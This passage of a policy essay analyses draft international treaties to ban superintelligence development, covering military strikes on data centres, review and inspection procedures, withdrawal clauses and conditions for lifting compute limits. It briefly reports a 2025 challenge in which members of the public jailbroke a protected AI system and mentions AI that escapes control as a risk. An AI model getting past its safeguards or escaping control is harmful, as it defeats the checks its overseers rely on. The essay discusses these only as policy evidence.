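Scher and colleagues list several precedents: UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. The UN Security Council approved the sanctions. The other three show that powerful states are willing to attack weapons programmes, which is useful evidence about deterrence but not about legality. The list omits the Osirak raid, which the Council unanimously condemned.

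### Pretexts and the review of strikes

Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armies, so destroying a rival's data centres would weaken it in ways unrelated to superintelligence. To prevent abuse, Article XII forbids using a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims. It also bans permanent occupation.

The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee shows how little such wording may achieve. It allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone in Cyprus "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by the military government in Greece. Turkish troops are still in the north of the island. MIRI's draft is more specific, but a government could describe even a long occupation as temporary. The public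 statement is a better safeguard, because other states can compare the announced targets with what the attacker hit.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China are the council's only initial members and decide by consensus, so neither could be condemned without its own vote. The website version is better on this point because a majority of the council's 15 members could rule against a great power. In both versions, a state that misused force could face sanctions, lose its AI chips or become a target itself.

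Article XI sets out a way to settle an accusation before anyone uses force. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then orders an inspection, the government must grant access within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope that states will wait for the result, but they admit that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary. Kellogg took much the same view of self-defence in 1928.

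States would often have time to wait before using force. If 100,000 H100 chips run at 40 per cent of their 16-bit capacity, they reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in about 29 days. The procedure is therefore too slow to prevent a small breach of the cap, but a small breach hardly justifies an airstrike. States could often complete the procedure before a run a hundred times larger ended, if they noticed the run early. The draft would be safer if it required them to do so before using force, unless the accused government refused to admit inspectors. Other states could confirm a refusal much more easily than they could assess one government's intelligence reports.

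### Leaving the agreement or relaxing it

A government that cannot obtain an exemption may try to leave. Article XV of the draft contains the usual clause letting each party judge for itself whether extraordinary events justify withdrawal. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves, so the remaining parties would still consider it bound by the ban. Scher and colleagues say they found no ready precedent for measures this strict. A government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to dismantle its own data centres during the notice period.

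The draft has no fixed end date and only suggests when the parties might lift the restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for conditions for lifting restrictions in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them specified how the parties would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their termination provisions dealt mainly with a state that wanted to leave early.

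He then rated several possible conditions for raising a limit on computing. The ratings covered *accuracy* (how well a condition tracks the real danger), *verifiability* (how easily everyone can tell whether the parties have met it) and *sovereignty* (how much freedom it leaves each state).

| Condition for relaxing or leaving the ban | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
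| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| The parties have set up a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium |

The last condition is closest to the ban's purpose but difficult to write down. Finke cites a study that Anthropic published in 2025, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours in total trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful content. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon. Companies would also have good reason to focus on passing whatever test the parties chose, even if that did little to reduce the danger.

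Finke recommends postponing the choice. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw for extraordinary reasons with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the shortest time in which a leading data centre has been built, and he wanted parties to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

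The short notice suits that situation, but not one where the withdrawing state already has the data centres. At the speeds above, 100,000 chips could complete a run a hundred times over the cap about a month after the notice expired, giving the other parties only four months to prepare. MIRI's 12-month notice period, with the chips removed by the time it ends, would protect the other parties better if the withdrawing state complied. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

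The five-year term creates a different risk, because the restrictions lapse if the parties cannot agree on conditions or an extension. A government that wants to end them only has to refuse every proposal. Finke expects developers who anticipate the end of such an agreement to use the remaining time to prepare for faster work. MIRI's draft instead keeps its limits in place until the United States and China both agree to relax them. That protects better against a hasty return to the AI race, but it would let either government prolong the ban after the danger had passed.
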